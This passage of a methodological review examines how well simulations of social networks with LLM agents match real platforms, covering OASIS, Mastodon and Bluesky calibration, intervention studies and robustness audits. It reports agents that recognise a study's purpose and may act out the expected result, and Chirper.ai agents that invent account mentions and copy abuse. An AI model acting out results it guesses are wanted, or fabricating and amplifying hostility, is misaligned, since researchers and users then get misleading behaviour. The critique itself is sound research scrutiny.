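Yang and colleagues found that the typical gap between the simulated and real curves was around 30% of the real curve's final value. If 200 people had really taken part by the end, that gap would be about 60 people. The simulation showed no clear bias in the average numbers of users or the average breadth, but its chains were too short. Yang and colleagues suspect that their simple recommender and thin user profiles missed the intermediaries who pass a post from one circle to the next.

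The match in the number of users is weaker evidence than it seems. The agents appear to represent the same people who actually reposted the message, since Yang and colleagues took the user list from the recorded repost chains. If so, the simulation didn't have to predict who on Twitter would take an interest, and it could never reach more people than the real post eventually did. Yang and colleagues also used 28 of the same 198 cases to compare language models and methods of matching posts to users, so the simulator was not tested entirely on new data.

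Results also varied between runs. The curves stayed close together in ten repeats of one case, but only six of ten runs gave similar results in another, where 33 other posts competed for attention.

Yang and colleagues also ran the 28 cases with the recommender switched off. Most posts stopped spreading early, after one prominent user had broadcast them to followers. Some entertainment posts still spread well because fans followed each other closely.

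This result shows that OASIS needs its recommender, but it doesn't show that Twitter needed one. Koley and Digrajkar date Twitter's algorithmic timeline to 2016, so at least the posts in the 2015 dataset spread without it. The simulated recommender may be making up for other ways users found posts, such as search and trending topics, which agents in this test could not use. It may also be making up for follow ties that had disappeared by the time Yang and colleagues collected the follow data, years after the posts.

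Yang and colleagues compared OASIS with one human experiment, which concerned votes rather than recommendations. In that experiment, published in 2013, Muchnik and colleagues gave randomly chosen online comments an initial like or dislike. Yang and colleagues repeated it with 3,600 agents and comments from Reddit. After an initial like, the comments' final scores were close to those in the human experiment. After an initial dislike, people tended to correct the score upwards, while agents tended to follow the dislike. If agents treat posts the same way, a simulated feed that ranks by votes will place posts with an early dislike lower than real users' votes would. The agents ran on a small model from 2024, and newer models may respond differently.

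### Mastodon, Bluesky and a simple benchmark

Koley and Digrajkar tuned their rule-based simulator on data from Mastodon. They drew agents' posting rates, interests and numbers of ties from the real distributions, then adjusted the settings until measures such as clustering matched the data. They state that this match is calibration, not validation.

The paper then compares simulated networks with samples of 500 users from Bluesky, another social network. The paper's summary reports errors of 4 to 6% for structural measures. A useful benchmark is the error from assuming, without any simulation, that Bluesky looks like Mastodon. The last two columns of the table make that comparison.

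| Measure | Bluesky | Simulation | Mastodon | Error, simulation | Error, assuming Mastodon's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 0.219 | 0.231 | 0.230 | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Average path between users | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| Share of ties returned | 0.336 | 0.354 | 0.370 | 5.4% | 10.1% |
| Correlation between neighbours' numbers of ties | −0.112 | −0.105 | −0.118 | 6.3% | 5.4% |
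| Content spread | 0.184 | 0.192 | 0.186 | 4.3% | 1.1% |
| User retention | 0.812 | 0.845 | 0.832 | 4.1% | 2.5% |
| Engagement rate | 0.139 | 0.145 | 0.152 | 4.3% | 9.4% |
| Shares per view | 0.408 | 0.421 | 0.435 | 3.2% | 6.6% |

The assumption is more accurate than the simulation on five of the eight measures, and both have an average error of about 5%. The Bluesky check therefore mainly shows that the two networks resemble each other.

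Koley and Digrajkar also tuned the model on Bluesky data from January to June 2024 and tested it on data from July to December. The errors rose to between 9 and 15%, with the largest for path length. They also compared the simulated network's growth with Bluesky's first 50 days and found a correlation of 0.89 for density. This correlation is weak evidence for the mechanism, because any two series that rise steadily will correlate strongly.

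Another reason to doubt the path lengths is that the paper is inconsistent about them. Its formula for how path length grows with the number of agents gives 8.3 for 500 agents, but the table of Bluesky results has 3.8.

The paper's main finding concerns switching a recommender on, but none of these comparisons involves doing so. Koley and Digrajkar describe Mastodon's servers as only now considering algorithmic feeds, so the data used for tuning can hardly show how users respond to one. They present their percentages as illustrations, not forecasts, and propose a test in which new servers would introduce recommendations at randomly chosen times and measure clustering after 30 days.

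### One intervention compared with a human experiment

*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, from November 2026, compares a change's effect on LLM agents with its effect on people. The researchers used OASIS but replaced its recommender with random feeds of 40 real posts from X. They gave some agents two extra news posts per feed and others four, and counted likes, comments, reposts and follows. One of the five authors works at Meta, and the other four work at universities.

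The researchers took their human data from a 2024 experiment by Yu and colleagues, which nudged YouTube's recommender into showing more news. People watched 1.01 more news videos per active day on YouTube, while the simulation produced 0.20 or 0.34 more news engagements per step. These raw effects aren't comparable because the platforms, behaviour and duration all differed. To compare them, the researchers divided the rise in news as a share of activity by the rise in news as a share of the feed.

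| | Extra news in the feed, percentage points | Extra news in activity, percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube users | 12.0 | 16.3 | 1.36 |
| Agents, two extra posts | 4.9 | 6.6 | 1.33 |
| Agents, four extra posts | 9.9 | 11.0 | 1.11 |

The simulated effect has the same direction as the effect in the YouTube experiment, and the ratio is roughly the same. But agents that picked posts at random would also engage with more news if they saw more of it, and their ratio would be 1. The informative part of the test is therefore how far the agents' ratio rises from 1 toward 1.36. With two extra posts, it came close to 1.36. The version with four extra posts is closer to the YouTube experiment in the amount of news added, and its ratio rose less than a third of the way.

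The researchers also dropped agents that never did anything, leaving 13,835 of the original 15,000. If the five groups began at equal size, this removed about 18% of the control group but only 4 to 6% of the others. The removal raises the control group's average, so the simulation probably slightly understates the effect on the number of news engagements.

The largest simulated effect, which has no human counterpart, came from moving two news posts to the top of the feed. This produced about 4.5 times as much news engagement as adding four posts in random places. In the control group, the first three of the 40 posts received 70% of all engagement. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll, whereas the language model receives the whole feed as one text and may neglect the middle of a long input. The researchers therefore advise caution about the size of the effect. The same caution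 applies to any simulation in which a language model processes a long ranked feed, because part of the ranking's apparent effect may come from how the model processes text.

They suggest a stricter test for future work, in which researchers use the simulation to make predictions and then run an experiment to see whether people behave as predicted.

Language models have predicted the results of some other experiments well. *Position* (2025), a defence of LLM simulations by Anthis and colleagues, cites a test on 70 preregistered experiments with representative samples of Americans. GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in the average effects, after adjustment for measurement error. Participants in such experiments generally respond on their own, but on a simulated platform each response changes what other agents see, so small errors can build up.

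### Results that depend on the set-up

If there is no human experiment to compare a simulation with, researchers can at least test its robustness by varying its details and checking whether the conclusion holds. Morini and colleagues varied the size of their network, and Tonin and colleagues changed the length of the lists from which language models chose friends.

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a simulated echo chamber. For 15 rounds, 100 agents with fixed ties and fixed views on regulating AI could post, repost or reply to their neighbours. The researchers measured the share of interactions within the same camp and the correlation between interacting agents' views.

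Slightly more homophily in the starting network raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.25, and a further small increase raised it to 0.29. The share of contact within camps rose from 46% to 54%, so most contact was now within camps rather than between them. Changing which camp held the best-connected positions had no significant effect on the correlation, but the share within camps varied between 69% and 76%. Conclusions about whether the hubs matter could therefore depend on which measure a researcher reports.

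Ye and colleagues do not count this sensitivity as a defect. Real networks also differ in homophily, so finding an effect in only some of them shows where it applies. Cinus and colleagues' results for account recommenders depended on the starting network in the same way. Sensitivity to details that should not matter is more worrying.

In October, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested such a detail by writing the agents' descriptions as either bullet points or prose. With GPT-5.2, switching formats changed the correlation by 0.19, more than varying starting homophily across its whole range had in May. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the change was only 0.002. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* likewise found that the instructions in agents' personas, not just their demographic labels, were the main cause of polarized networks.

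The audits disagree about which settings matter. In the May audit, doubling the feed from five to ten posts strengthened the echo chamber, while changing the probability that an agent was active made no significant difference. In the October audit, that probability mattered for all four model families, and feed size hardly mattered for any. GPT-5.2 was the main model in May and one of the four in October, so a change of model doesn't explain the reversal. One audit is evidently not enough to establish which settings are safe to ignore.

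Some results have been reproduced. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) reran an echo-chamber simulation by Wang and colleagues and again found that polarization grew. Its final level was 2.72 when agents saw similar views, 2.43 when they saw random ones and 1.80 when they saw opposing ones. The rerun was unlikely to match the original exactly, partly because companies change the models behind their services. Researchers could at least record which configuration produced the responses, using an identifier called the system fingerprint, but *ODD+LLM* (2026) found that none of 28 published simulations reported it.

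### Agents that recognise the experiment

Language models are trained on a great deal of social science, so an agent may act out the expected result if a prompt makes the purpose of a study obvious.

Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026) reports on a review of 576 simulations from 350 papers. The reviewers showed the simulations' instructions to several language models, which identified the purpose of the study in 65.2% of tests. They also found that 50.6% of the prompts contained restrictions that could influence or even predetermine the outcome. Some researchers claimed to observe spontaneous interaction although their agents never really interacted over time.

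The review, which the news report does not name, is probably a later version of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025). That paper uses a language model to check whether instructions are leading or reveal the hypothesis, and rewrites any that fail. It also repeats earlier simulations, including one of network growth in which agents at an imaginary dinner reception choose as friends a fixed number of the people they have just met.

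A model that can guess a study's purpose doesn't necessarily act on the guess, so the reruns are better evidence that guessing matters. According to Huxiu, the researchers repeated five representative simulations with these problems under control, and the original group behaviour often disappeared or reversed. Five out of 576 is a small sample, so the share of published results that would fail is unknown. Simulations of echo chambers seem especially vulnerable because the expected result is so well known. The prompt used by Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, for example, told agents that a strongly opposing post can provoke resistance.

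### LLM agents outside an experiment

Researchers can avoid leading prompts by studying Chirper.ai, where agents post and follow each other without a researcher's hypothesis in their instructions. *Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 65,000 of these agents with Mastodon users. The paper gives the number of Mastodon users as 117,000 in one place and 177,000 in another.

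The agents wrote longer posts than Mastodon users, used more emojis and disclosed personal details more often. They mentioned other accounts in 31% of posts, compared with 3% on Mastodon, but many of those accounts did not exist. Of nearly 233,000 mentions of accounts missing from the dataset, 99.8% were of accounts that did not exist. The paper's summary wrongly applies this figure to all mentions. Agents also copied hostility. Comments on abusive posts were about eight times as likely to be abusive as comments on other posts.

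The follow graph partly resembled human networks. Hashemi and Macy, who studied the same platform, found that a few accounts had very many ties and that agents returned follows about as often as people do. But unusually many agents had between 10 and 25 ties, and the network lacked a clear "small-world" structure. Zhu and colleagues measured an average clustering of only 0.095.

Low clustering among LLM agents could distort a simulated test of account recommendations. Before Twitter began suggesting accounts, most new ties there already closed a triangle, linking two users who shared a connection. If agents rarely form such ties unaided, friend-of-a-friend suggestions will seem to add more clustering than they would among people. However, comparing Chirper.ai with Mastodon can't show whether the agents cause the low clustering, because the platforms also differ in how users find each other.

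### What a minimal model has to show

Some modellers don't aim to forecast. Veider and colleagues left their model uncalibrated, and Larooij and Törnberg deliberately kept their platform simple. The defence of such models is that they test whether a mechanism can produce an outcome. In the classic case, Schelling showed that neighbourhoods can segregate even if every resident would accept a mixed one, so a segregated city does not prove that its residents are intolerant. His argument doesn't depend on matching any real city, and extra detail would only have made the cause harder to find.

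The defence holds for claims that an effect is possible, but not for claims that it occurs on a given platform or about how large it is. Ye and colleagues therefore ask for modest checks when a simulation is used only to suggest a hypothesis, stronger ones when it is used to explain why something happens, and the strongest when it is used to support a policy.

Even a claim about a mechanism needs evidence that the mechanism produced the result, rather than some arbitrary setting. The approach in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* is to change the supposed cause inside the simulation, test whether the effect holds across language models and wordings, and check the agents' recorded actions for the proposed sequence of events.

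A simple platform with LLM agents is harder to defend than a simple set of rules. Schelling's agents follow a rule that can be stated in one sentence. On Larooij and Törnberg's platform, nobody set how strongly the agents prefer their own party, so the experiment can't show how strong that preference must be for them to separate. Researchers could find out by replacing the language model's choices with a written rule and varying the rule's strength.
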